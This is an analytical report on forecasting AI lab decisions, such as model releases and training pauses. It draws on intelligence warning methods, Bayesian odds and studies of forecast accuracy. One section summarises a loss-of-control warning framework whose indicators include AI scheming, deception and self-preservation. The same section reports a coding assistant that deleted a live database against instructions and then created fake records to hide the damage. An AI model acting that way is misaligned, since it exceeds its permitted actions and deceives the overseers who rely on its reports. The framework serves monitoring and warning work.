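The best-known success is the American and British warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that officials in Washington saw troop movements and other worrying intelligence by October 2021, and that about 90,000 Russian troops were near the border by early November. Russia had massed a similar force that spring without invading, so analysts could not tell a bluff from preparation for war by the number of troops alone.

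Other sources filled part of the gap. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that the United States probably could not listen to Vladimir Putin himself and had more likely intercepted people further down. Unlike Vajpayee, who had needed only a small group, Putin had to involve more officials as he gave orders, and they had to tell others, so an operation of that size was very hard to keep secret.

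William Burns, the CIA director, also went to Moscow about three months before the invasion. Massicot (2023) recounts that Burns told Nikolai Patrushev, a hawkish adviser to Putin, that the Americans knew of the plan. Patrushev did not discuss it and just looked him in the eye, and Burns took this to mean that the Russian army could do what it wanted. Burns and the American ambassador told President Joe Biden that Moscow had made up its mind. Burns's impression was vivid and personal, like the one that had misled Chamberlain, but he already had detailed intelligence to compare it with. It is unclear how final Putin's decision was by then. Biden did not say publicly that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade until 18 February 2022, six days before the attack.

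Much of the intelligence is still secret, and most of the accounts come from people who turned out to be right. Drezner (2023), in *What I Learned about how the U.S. Handled the Run-Up*, cautions that oral histories of the crisis always contain some self-serving commentary. But more recent testimony supports the main point. Admiral Tony Radakin, who led Britain's armed forces from 2021 to 2025, told Freedman and Freedman (2026), in *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami*, that "extraordinary intelligence" helped Britain commit early to Ukraine.

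Several European governments saw some of this intelligence and still doubted that Putin would attack. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to be monstrously expensive and thought Russia had other options. Kent's analysts had reasoned about Khrushchev in much the same way. The historian Tooze points to another reason, the memory of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States had justified with false intelligence about weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging the economy. Many Ukrainians had lived with the threat since 2014 and shared his doubts. His public calm may not have reflected what he believed in private.

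Washington correctly predicted that Putin would invade Ukraine, but it also expected a quick Russian victory, which senior officials later admitted was a mistake (The Intercept, October 2022). American officials concluded after the invasion that Putin's advisers were "afraid to tell him the truth" (Fortune, 2022), so he probably did not meet Kent's condition that a leader be well informed. French analysts correctly judged that the war would do Russia great harm, and this led them to forecast, wrongly, that Putin would not invade. The Americans' mistake may even have helped them, because they overrated the Russian army much as Putin did and so found it easier to believe that he would use it.

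### Reading the leaders of AI labs

Stated aims deserve more weight than the costly-signal theory gives them, particularly when a leader has repeated an aim to supporters for years and has just gained the power to act on it. They are better evidence of whether a leader will act than of when. The BJP's manifesto gave no date, and neither did Dario Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development. But historians remember Hitler's writings and the BJP's manifesto because the aims in them came true. Leaders also drop aims quietly, as the labs have done several times when revising their safety frameworks.

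A reassurance given in answer to a direct question is much weaker evidence. Indian leaders gave one in April 1998, and in August 2026 Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause, though it had very probably already paused some training. A lab's spokesperson, like an Indian diplomat, may sincerely deny a plan they haven't been told about. A regulator should therefore ask the person who will make the decision, and also ask how many others know about it.

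Lab leaders frequently meet ministers, journalists and podcast hosts, so many outsiders feel they know them. Even people who work closely with a leader can disagree about him. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and the employees who demanded his return had all seen far more of him than any official will. A government could reduce the influence of personal charm by having someone who did not attend the meeting write the forecast from notes of what the executive committed to. Organisations that specialise in measuring computing power or test scores may make the opposite mistake of inferring leaders' intentions from those measurements, as American agencies did with Soviet missiles, although greater capability can be a reason either to release a model or to hold it back.

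Costly signals are harder to read at a lab than the theory suggests, because outsiders rarely know how much the lab gave up. Anthropic's delay to pre-training was a much smaller sacrifice than it looks if the company had planned to spend that time on later stages of training anyway. Moving experienced researchers from pre-training to security is probably a more reliable sign of a change in priorities, since it slows the company's main work. But like the air defences in Cuba, the move could be explained by more than one plan. A lab might be preparing for a long pause, or securing a dangerous model so that it can release it sooner. OpenAI gave a safety committee the power to halt launches, but it did so to win approval for its restructuring, so the concession is weak evidence of what Altman wants.

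Outsiders are also likely to assume that lab leaders reason the way outsiders do. Someone who considers a model too dangerous to release may give a launch almost no chance, but the decision depends on whether the chief executive thinks the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level of danger in September 2026 and judged that it could release the model anyway. As in the earlier calculation for Khrushchev, a forecaster should estimate separately how likely the executive is to share the outsider's view of the danger and what the executive would do in each case. Kent's conditions are less reassuring about labs than about governments, because a chief executive such as OpenAI's can decide without waiting for advisers.

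A government might try to correct for this by hiring former lab employees to play executives. Kent described an intelligence service that had staffed a mock Kremlin with former Communists, who soon produced perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems that Khrushchev would have ignored. Former employees would know how a lab makes its decisions, but many left because they disagreed with the executives they would be playing.

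Some lab decisions are much easier to detect than others. Like the invasion of Ukraine, a public launch involves many people. Engineers, sales staff and outside partners have to prepare for it, and word can spread. Keeping a finished model inside the company requires few new orders and might involve even fewer people than India's nuclear tests did. Forecasters should therefore expect to predict launches better than decisions to withhold a model, even if they understand the executives equally well in both cases.

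## Which indicators worked, and how to weigh them

A public launch takes more people and more preparation than a decision to withhold a model, so it gives outsiders more to notice. Intelligence agencies apply the same idea in a method called indications and warning. Analysts work out in advance which steps a hostile move would require, watch for those steps, and warn when enough of them appear. American agencies began listing such steps in about 1948 because they feared a surprise Soviet attack. Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) explains the method. It condenses a classified handbook she wrote in the early 1970s, after more than twenty years as a warning analyst for the US government.

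### Working back from the decision

Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take before acting, and an indication as information that the adversary is taking that step. For example, "calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists left for their depot last Tuesday is an indication.

She quotes Frank Denny, a director of the National Indications Center, where she worked, on the reasoning involved. A government decides to attack, plans its preparations and carries them out. Analysts see fragments of the preparations, use them to reconstruct the plan, and infer the decision from the plan. Denny warned that this works only for analysts who already accept that the government might attack, because others won't recognise the activity as preparation for an attack. In the summer of 1968, analysts who thought it would be irrational for the Soviet Union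 to invade Czechoslovakia tended to explain its troop movements as political pressure.

The same exercise for a lab starts with one specific decision, such as releasing a model, and lists the steps it requires. Before a lab can sell a model, it has to finish safety tests, set aside chips to serve customers and write instructions for developers. For each step, the forecaster asks what it would look like from outside, who could see it and how early. The list for a training pause is much shorter because stopping a run takes little more than an instruction. The forecaster can therefore tell before watching for a pause that there will be few public signs of one.

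Grabo describes three sources for a list of indicators: logic and long precedent, the adversary's written doctrine, and the adversary's behaviour in a recent crisis. She valued evidence from real crises highly, and American agencies revised their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia. For AI labs, the closest equivalent to doctrine is their safety frameworks, and the recent crises are the pauses of 2026.

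Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, rank indicators by how well they point to one particular future and by how early the information arrives. Information available more than six months ahead gets the highest mark for timing.

Analysts should also decide in advance which evidence will trigger which response, because people in a crisis are good at explaining away what they don't want to believe. A threshold based on one or two very unusual steps is more practical than a count such as "half the items on the list", which would be useless. Grabo writes that ticking off items "has never produced warning, and it never will". She points out that even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of a full list, and that collectors detect only part of that fraction.

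Two of her working habits suit labs particularly well. Analysts should file each event under the date it happened, not the date they heard about it. Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 disclosed decisions from February, April and August, which would look like one burst of activity in a file arranged by publication date. Analysts should also separate negative indications, where somebody has checked that a step has not happened, from a lack of information. In mid-August 2026, an outsider who had not heard of a pause at Anthropic only lacked information, which is much weaker evidence against a pause than a negative indication would have been.

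Agencies have disagreed about who should watch for signs of an attack. The editor's note to Davis (2003), a CIA paper on warning, repeats the agency's view that "every analyst is a warning analyst". Grabo wanted specialists who were not expected to write daily reports. She reasoned that the last days before an attack often bring fewer new signs than the weeks before, so someone who reports only the latest news may conclude that the danger has passed. American concern about Czechoslovakia eased in early August 1968, when Soviet combat units were in place but had not invaded. Supplies were still moving, and the invasion began on 20 August.

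### What each kind of evidence was worth

The table compares five kinds of evidence, using the cases described earlier and some of Grabo's. The last column is a rough judgement, because nobody counted how often each kind of evidence appeared without an attack.

| Evidence | What it showed | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Iraqi supply convoys near Kuwait, 1990; Soviet seizure of civilian trucks, 1968 | About 10 days; over 3 weeks | Few known for supplies; massed troops alone misled observers of Russia in spring 2021 |
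| Well-placed human sources | Ashraf Marwan named the day of the 1973 attack on Israel | About 10 hours | Some: Marwan had wrongly predicted war before |
| Intercepted or stolen plans | Hamas's method of attack; Russia's plan to invade Ukraine | Over a year; about 4 months | Plans may be genuine but never carried out |
| Public statements | The BJP's nuclear promise, 1998; Saddam Hussein's threat to Kuwait, 1990 | About 2 months from taking office; about 2 weeks | Frequent: Saddam also threatened Israel in 1990 |
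| General tension | A change in Soviet officials' manner before the Berlin blockade, 1948 | A few weeks | Frequent: fears for Romania, 1968 |

Logistics has the best record of the five indicators. To supply its invasion force in 1968, the Soviet Union took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest. Grabo thought only an actual invasion could explain this, whereas the movement of combat divisions might, with some difficulty, have been interpreted as a mere threat. She recommends asking "how rare is it?" about any sign. Armies move troops for many reasons, but they seldom assign prisoner-of-war interrogators to front-line units unless they expect to take prisoners.

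Still, physical preparations can escape notice. In 1962 the Soviet Union moved thousands of troops and whole missile regiments to its ports without a rumour reaching the West, and American analysts noticed something unusual only once the ships were at sea. In August 1961 East Germany closed the border inside Berlin after preparing almost in view of Western patrols. Analysts had studied the available signs carefully and expected it to close the routes into Berlin from the East German countryside instead.

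Plans and human sources can reveal things that convoy movements don't, but their lead times vary greatly. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that a warning's success is a matter of degree. Marwan's warning, for example, was right but late. Grabo ranks the enemy's order to attack first among specific indicators and the plan second, but officials who obtain either one often suspect a trick.

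Public statements are most useful when they depart from a speaker's habits or ask people to do something. North Korea abused the United States so constantly that its propaganda didn't help predict when it might act. In 1964 and 1965, North Vietnam publicly called for large numbers of recruits. American analysts who counted only units they could identify accepted only a very small increase in the size of its army. Warning analysts took the appeals seriously and suggested that the army might have doubled, an estimate the agencies accepted a year later.

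General tension is the hardest kind of evidence to judge. A few weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin, General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled Washington that he felt "a subtle change in Soviet attitude" which he could not define. He was right that something was coming, but he expected war rather than a blockade. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, many of the people it had surprised most became the most worried that Romania would be next, despite almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering there. Forecasters who missed one training pause may likewise be too quick to predict another.

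### Precise warning and a willing listener

Most studies of surprise examine attacks that succeeded. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares them with attacks that were prevented. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, Dahl found that prevention depended on precise, tactical intelligence about the particular attack and on decision-makers willing to act on it. Broad strategic warnings and more imaginative analysis made much less difference. Dahl therefore rejects Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor. *Constructing Cassandra*, a review in the CIA's journal, explains that he thinks the Americans had failed to collect the specific intelligence they needed, so sorting signals from noise would not have helped.

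Grabo took nearly the opposite view and blamed most failures on poor analysis of information that agencies already held. The disagreement arises partly because the two views concern different kinds of event. An invasion requires weeks of heavy transport, but a terrorist plot may involve only a handful of people and no noticeable transport. Grabo called it "ridiculous and grossly unfair" to expect agencies to predict coups and assassinations, which a few people plan in secret.

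An executive's decision to keep a model internal, or to halt a training run, is more like a coup than an invasion in this respect. Dahl is therefore the better guide to those decisions, and Grabo to public launches. A Belfer Center policy brief that makes Dahl's argument adds that usable warnings of terrorist attacks come mostly from local sources. For a lab, the equivalent sources would be employees, contractors and testers with access, more than analysts who read its blog.

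Dahl's comparison is good evidence that precise warning helps, but weaker evidence that broad warning does not. The appendix to his book lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets. Investigators usually know about a foiled plot because somebody learned enough to stop it, so many plots on such a list will involve precise intelligence. Attackers who gave up because a general alert had tightened security would seldom appear on it.

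The need for a willing listener is less controversial. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case American agencies produced an unambiguous warning, but presidents and defence leaders who were pursuing other policies mostly failed to recognise it. The use of a warning also depends on the listener's job. A military commander may act on an incomplete report that a police officer would set aside because it could not be used as evidence in a trial. A regulator that could question a lab only after proving it had broken the law would ignore most useful warnings about it.

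### From evidence to odds

Grabo's question about rarity is half of a calculation. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the decision is coming than if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance of starting a training pause in any given month, or odds of 1 to 49. The lab discloses a security incident and moves engineers to security work, and its chief executive gives a speech in favour of slowing down. All the numbers here are invented.

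| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a pause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Disclosed incident | 5 | 5 to 49 | 9% |
| Engineers moved to security | 3 | 15 to 49 | 23% |
| Speech for slowing down | 1.2 | 18 to 49 | 27% |

The speech barely changes the forecast, because chief executives give such speeches in many months when they pause nothing.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. A lab that has just had an incident will probably move engineers to security whether or not it plans to pause. The forecaster should therefore look only at labs that have had an incident, and estimate how much more common such a move is before a pause than otherwise. If that ratio is 1.5 instead of 3, the final odds are 9 to 49, or about 16 percent. The actuaries' slides suggest using several middling indicators to "triangulate"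 on one future, but three signs with a single cause may provide little more evidence than one.

If half of all pauses follow a public incident, and one in ten months without a pause also has an incident, the ratio for an incident is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. Selective disclosure can distort this ratio. If the public record showed incidents before 80 percent of pauses, as in the earlier example of ten pauses, the ratio would appear to be 8, and the forecast in the table would rise from 27 percent to 37 percent even though the true ratio was still 5.

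The lack of an incident is also evidence. With the same figures, its likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers a 2 percent forecast to roughly 1.1 percent. This applies only if the forecaster would have heard about an incident if one had happened.

Grabo reports two attempts to apply the theorem to past crises. One study found that the evidence available in mid-September 1962 gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against Soviet strategic missiles in Cuba, and that the odds were even by the end of the first week of October. Three weeks of reports had more than tripled the odds that the missiles were there, while Sherman Kent's board saw reason only to soften its wording. Another study put the odds of a major Chinese intervention in Korea at 3 to 1 in favour by mid-November 1950. Grabo believed that the best-informed warning analysts would have gone as high as 5 to 1.

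Both studies were done after the event, and she warns that such work can look better than it is by leaving out the irrelevant reports analysts had to read at the time. She also expected analysts who reached an uncomfortably high figure to go back and lower their ratios. She thought the method's main benefit was making people examine every piece of evidence and find out where they disagreed, which mattered much more than whether the answer came to 65 or 75 percent.

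Some decisions have no comparable cases to set the starting odds. Grabo suggests five questions about a government that may go to war: are its leaders committed to the goal, could force achieve it, do they have enough force, have they run out of alternatives, and can they tolerate the risk? For the Soviet Union in August 1968, all five answers were yes. But the questions work only if the analyst sees the leaders' position as they do. In 1973, Israel thought Egypt was too weak to attack, but Anwar Sadat needed only a limited military success to achieve his political goal.

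### Why most alarms about rare events are false

If training pauses are rare, an alarm can sound before most of them and most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose a monitoring group's alarm sounds before 80 percent of pauses and also in 10 percent of months without one. If 2 percent of months bring a pause, 1,000 months will contain 20 pauses, and the alarm will sound before 16 of them. It will also sound in 98 of the other 980 months, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14 percent, will precede a pause.

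Catching every pause would raise that figure only to 17 percent, but cutting false alarms from 10 percent of quiet months to 1 percent would raise it to 62 percent. When pauses are rare, a monitoring group gains more from signs that almost never appear in quiet months than from signs that appear before every pause.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, and 2 percent may be too low for the labs of 2026. Counting each lab's months separately, OpenAI and Anthropic had 22 months from January to November, and they disclosed pauses or delays in training that started in at least three of them. At that rate, about 14 percent, the same alarm would be right 56 percent of the time. Three cases, all from the second half of one year, are too few to establish a base rate, so a careful forecaster would report the result for several possible rates.

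An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify a private question to a lab. If early knowledge of a pause is worth twenty times the trouble of asking, a regulator should ask whenever the probability exceeds 5 percent. A campaign group considering a public alarm needs a much higher threshold, so each response should have its own. The National Intelligence University (2024) treats warning as communication meant to prompt and enable a response, and by that definition a probability that isn't connected to an action is an incomplete warning.

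### Watching AI systems instead of executives

In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, apply indications and warning to the risk that operators can no longer restrain or correct an AI system. They adopt the distinction between indicators and indications, but the adversary whose steps they list is the AI system itself.

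The framework's seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals learned wrongly in training, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its six warning levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental loss of control with large-scale harm. The framework came out of four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis exercises.

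Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or in real use. A single new example of deception is therefore weak evidence, by Grabo's test of rarity, that a disaster is near. A rise in its frequency would be more informative, but the levels rely partly on incident counts, which will grow as more people use AI even if each system behaves no worse.

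One of their examples also shows why thresholds need careful wording. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. The authors class this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The database case arguably meets every condition except widespread incidents, so it would count as level 4 if most of the conditions were enough, but as something much milder if all were necessary.

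The framework alone could not have predicted any of the lab decisions of 2026, because it doesn't cover chief executives, competitors or revenue. Forecasters can still use it as evidence, since an incident that ranks as serious on its scale makes a pause in training more likely. The increase is smaller if labs have often continued training after similar incidents.

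## How accurate forecasts have been

Researchers have scored thousands of forecasts about international politics, but very few about AI releases and almost none about training pauses. Many of the political forecasts were highly accurate, though it is much less clear that the same skill would help predict a decision a chief executive makes in private.

### Intelligence analysts

The most encouraging result comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each prediction a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and experts from outside their division later judged what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to something that happened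 or below 50 percent to something that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074.

To judge that score, we need to know what a forecaster with no special insight would have got. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes break the analysts' score into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

The analysts scored 0.182, or 76 percent of the maximum possible, for giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Their calibration error was 0.016.

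Most of that loss came from too much caution. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75 percent forecast to 90 percent, every 90 percent forecast to certainty, and so on down the scale would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting this correction. There have been far too few training pauses so far to work out such a correction for them.

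Some predictions were too unclear to score. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely. Other predictions had no number and said only that something "could" or "might" happen. Adding the ambiguous cases raised the Brier score to 0.090, and treating the vague predictions as 50 percent forecasts raised it to 0.097, both of which are still very good scores.

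A more serious difficulty is that the analysts chose what to predict. They could leave out questions with no good answer, while a regulator has to ask about the model that worries it, even when there is little evidence. But a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. It covered 3,622 forecasts, of which the researchers could score 2,013. The most prominent judgements in the reports were as accurate as the rest.

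### Experts, tournaments and an internal market

Academic experts have done much worse than the Canadian analysts. Mandel and Barnes compare their results with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which even the best group's forecasts explained only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes. Tetlock's experts did better than undergraduates but far worse than statistical models, and tended to be overconfident. The two groups answered different questions, so the gap does not show that the analysts are nearly four times as good. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability also helped the analysts, who had to defend each forecast to managers and sceptical readers, while Tetlock's experts knew their answers would stay anonymous.

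Tetlock and others later ran forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers competed to predict world events. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, so luck can't explain all of their success. Training in probability made forecasts more accurate, as did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons.

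*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a common misconception that the best of these volunteers, known as superforecasters, beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. One tournament team did outperform the intelligence community, but partly because it had a better method of combining many people's forecasts. The same review found surprisingly few studies that compare generalists with experts, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. A government forecasting what a lab will do therefore has no strong reason to rely only on AI specialists or only on generalists.

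American intelligence agencies have also run a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Traders used points instead of money. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, comments on a study that compared the market with the agencies' written reports. The study used 99 questions taken from 41 reports. Because the reports rarely contained numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. The market prices were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the reports.

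Mandel thinks it is too soon to conclude that the market was more accurate. One good reason for doubt is that the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. Their estimates differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, so some of the error may come from the readers rather than the reports' authors. The market wasn't very reliable either, since only four of the 15 events it rated at around 70 percent happened.

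None of these results separates out forecasts about a single leader's choice. Mandel and Barnes recorded each forecast's difficulty, importance and time frame, but not whether it depended on one person's decision. At least one came close to being such a forecast, giving a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would "make a strategic decision to launch an offensive war" within six months. But most countries start no war in most six-month periods, so an analyst could look skilful by making many such forecasts without understanding any leader.

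A very good average can also hide a lack of skill on this kind of question. Suppose that 100 of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts concerned one leader's choice, and that the analysts did no better on those than if they had said 50 percent every time. The average would still have been 0.074 if they had scored 0.062 on the rest. The Canadian record is good evidence that careful people can forecast politics, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would correctly predict an executive's decision.

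### When a model will come out

Outsiders have forecast release dates more often than any other part of the problem. In March 2023, Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a record, opened a question on when OpenAI would release GPT-5. About 1,200 people took part. Their last estimate for the release date was 14 August 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August.

Predicting a launch date to within a week is less impressive when the launch is near, because by then there are usually public signs of it. The estimates from August 2023 and August 2024 would be a much better test. A government that needs a year to prepare for a model also gains little from an excellent forecast in the final week.

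A longer-range forecast, of GPT-6's release date, was about four to six months too late. *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) put the question to Metaculus users in August 2025. By October, 16 people had answered, and their combined estimate was 9 March 2027, 17 months away. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI was still preparing to release the model, GPT-6 Astra, and by 17 November it had launched a successor, so the wait was between 11 and 13 months.

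Short-range forecasts can miss as well. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026. A week earlier, traders on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, gave only a 38 percent chance that Anthropic would release it by the end of May, according to *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release* (Miller, 2026). Prices on such markets are also less precise than they look, because small trades can move them. *Impact of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Release on Market Predictions* (Value the Markets) reports that a $258 trade was enough to move the price for a 16 April release by five percentage points, although traders had exchanged more than $130,000 on that outcome.

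All three models came out sooner than forecasters expected, possibly because AI progress was speeding up. But three releases are too few to establish a lasting bias, and OpenAI's August pause shows how easily a lab can release later than expected. Someone forecasting a launch a year ahead should allow for an error of about half a year in either direction. That range should become much narrower in the last few weeks, although traders can miss a launch only days away, as the Opus 4.7 price shows.

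### In what form

On 26 March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos. The next day, Polymarket opened a market titled *Claude Mythos released by…?* Anthropic restricted the model to partners on 7 April, and traders then had to judge whether the public would get access by the end of June.

On 2 May, the price in *Claude Mythos released by…?* implied a 21 percent chance of release by the market's deadline. By 14 May, it had fallen to 11 percent. If a release had been equally likely on each remaining day, the passing of twelve days would have lowered the price only to about 17 percent, so traders had also become more doubtful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, 26 days later.

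It is hard to say whether the traders were wrong, because under a strict reading of Polymarket's rules, neither Fable 5 nor Claude Mythos 5 qualified. The rules required a model that the public could use and that either had "Claude Mythos" in its name or was confirmed to be the leaked model. Fable 5 had a different name and was a new model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and the rules listed that name as an example that would count, but only partners could use the model.

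A market trading in June, *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10*, had looser rules that counted any model Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class" or similar. A related contract on a release by 9 June, with $1.21 million traded, stood at 100 percent after the launch. Another Polymarket question, *Next Mythos-class model released by August 31, 2026*, described Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model. The table gives the Brier scores for the May prices under each reading.

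| Price for release by 30 June | Score if Fable 5 counts | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, on 2 May | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 11%, on 14 May | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The same forecast was therefore either very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on whether a safer model with a new name counts as a release of Mythos. Some traders may have expected a model much like Fable 5 and still bet against the contract because of how its rules defined a release. The market's page already mentioned a "derisked variant" as a possibility in May. A government official who read the 11 percent as the chance that the public would soon have AI as capable as Mythos would have been badly misled.

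The Metaculus question on GPT-6 had a milder version of the same problem. It was about a model with that name, but in August 2026 the public knew the coming model only as Astra. If OpenAI had sold it as another version of GPT-5, the question would have stayed open even after the model it was meant to track went on sale.

Nobody in these markets was asked to predict the form of a release directly, such as whether Anthropic would add filters or keep an unfiltered version for partners. The results therefore show how much the form can change a score, but provide almost no evidence of how well outsiders can predict it. Press reports also helped little with predicting the date. The News International's *Anthropic to release Mythos AI publicly on June 9* (2026) passed on reports of the launch date only on 9 June itself, and used the name Mythos.

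### Whether a lab will release a model at all

All the release markets had deadlines, so a "no" could mean that the lab was late or that it would never release the model. A market on "never" would be nearly impossible to settle, because a company can always change its mind. The May prices came after Anthropic had announced that it was restricting Mythos Preview. Prices between 27 March and 6 April would be the best test of whether traders predicted the restriction, because the model's existence was public then but Anthropic's decision was not.

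The closest thing to a scored forecast of a lab's judgement comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey's 421 respondents predicted events in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI analysed how well they did. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, which help decide what safeguards a model needs before launch. No question covered release dates.

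The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI's cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65 percent chance that its autonomous behaviour rating would do the same, and a 30 percent chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent each time.

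This is only weak evidence that the respondents misread OpenAI. If their probabilities had been exactly right and the three ratings independent, all three would still have risen about 12 percent of the time. A fourth question, on the risk that models could be used to persuade people, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Any question that depends on a lab's own rules can become unanswerable if the lab changes them before the forecast period ends.

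The respondents did better at predicting test scores. They expected the best AI system to reach 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it reached 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, they expected 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that some of them overestimated how reluctant labs would be to publish a high hacking score because it would invite scrutiny. The respondents also underestimated revenue, which is one of the main reasons to release a model. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

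On this evidence, a forecast of whether a lab will release a particular model should stay close to the base rate unless the forecaster has specific information about that model. Test scores may be predictable a year ahead, but nobody has shown that outsiders can predict well what executives will decide to do about them.

### Training pauses

There is even less evidence on pauses. An early question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, was whether one of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training above a certain size for safety reasons. On a play-money copy of the question, the price fell from 12 percent in an earlier snapshot to 4 percent. No lab is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline, so the low prices look right. But someone who always predicts that a rare event won't happen will also usually be right,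 and will miss the event when it does happen.

The question also defined a pause very narrowly. A pause of any length would have counted, but only if it covered all of a lab's large training runs. The pauses of 2026 each covered only part of a lab's training. A forecaster who had given the original question a low probability for 2026 as well could have been correct under its wording without anticipating any of those pauses.

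By the autumn of 2026, traders took the possibility much more seriously. On 10 October, Polymarket announced a "40% chance Anthropic pauses AI training by end of month." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) treated this as the chance that the company would halt all training, and warned of the effect on chip and data-centre suppliers. Polymarket's post did not explain what would count as a pause. At the end of August, some of Anthropic's riskier training tasks were still on hold with no public date for their return, so under a loose enough definition, Anthropic may already have been pausing some training.

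Anthropic is not known to have announced a new pause in October. It announced the delay to pre-training on 30 November, 51 days after Polymarket's post and 30 days after the deadline. The traders may have been roughly right that a pause was coming but wrong about the month. In September, Dario Amodei had published an essay in favour of slowing down, so the price may reflect a general impression that a pause was coming, or bets by people who knew more.

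If the market required an announcement by 31 October, the 40 percent forecast would score 0.16. A forecaster who used 14 percent, the rough monthly rate of pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, would score 0.02. The second score is much better, but it is only weak evidence that 14 percent was the better forecast, because events with a 40 percent chance fail to happen three times out of five.

Amodei's announcement did not give the date of Anthropic's decision to delay. If the company had decided by late October, the traders would have been right about the decision and still lost their bets. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* describes a similar dispute over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, had sold any by the end of May. Confirmation came after the deadline, and Polymarket settled the market as "no". One angry trader replied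 that it should have been "an event-based market, not a disclosure-timing market".

Under the same rule, someone who correctly inferred OpenAI's August pause from the Hugging Face attack and bet on a pause by 15 August would have lost, because OpenAI did not disclose the pause until 18 August. A trader therefore has to multiply the chance of a pause by the chance that the lab will disclose it in time. If those chances are 50 percent and 40 percent, the right price is 20 percent, and a reader who takes that price as the chance of a pause will greatly underestimate how likely a pause is.

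Even with perfectly worded questions, it would take years to learn whether anyone can predict pauses. Suppose the true chance of a pause at one lab is 40 percent every month, and one forecaster always says 40 percent while another always says 14 percent. It would take about 57 monthly forecasts, or nearly five years, to clearly distinguish the first forecaster's better score from luck.

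## What labs show from the outside before a release or a pause

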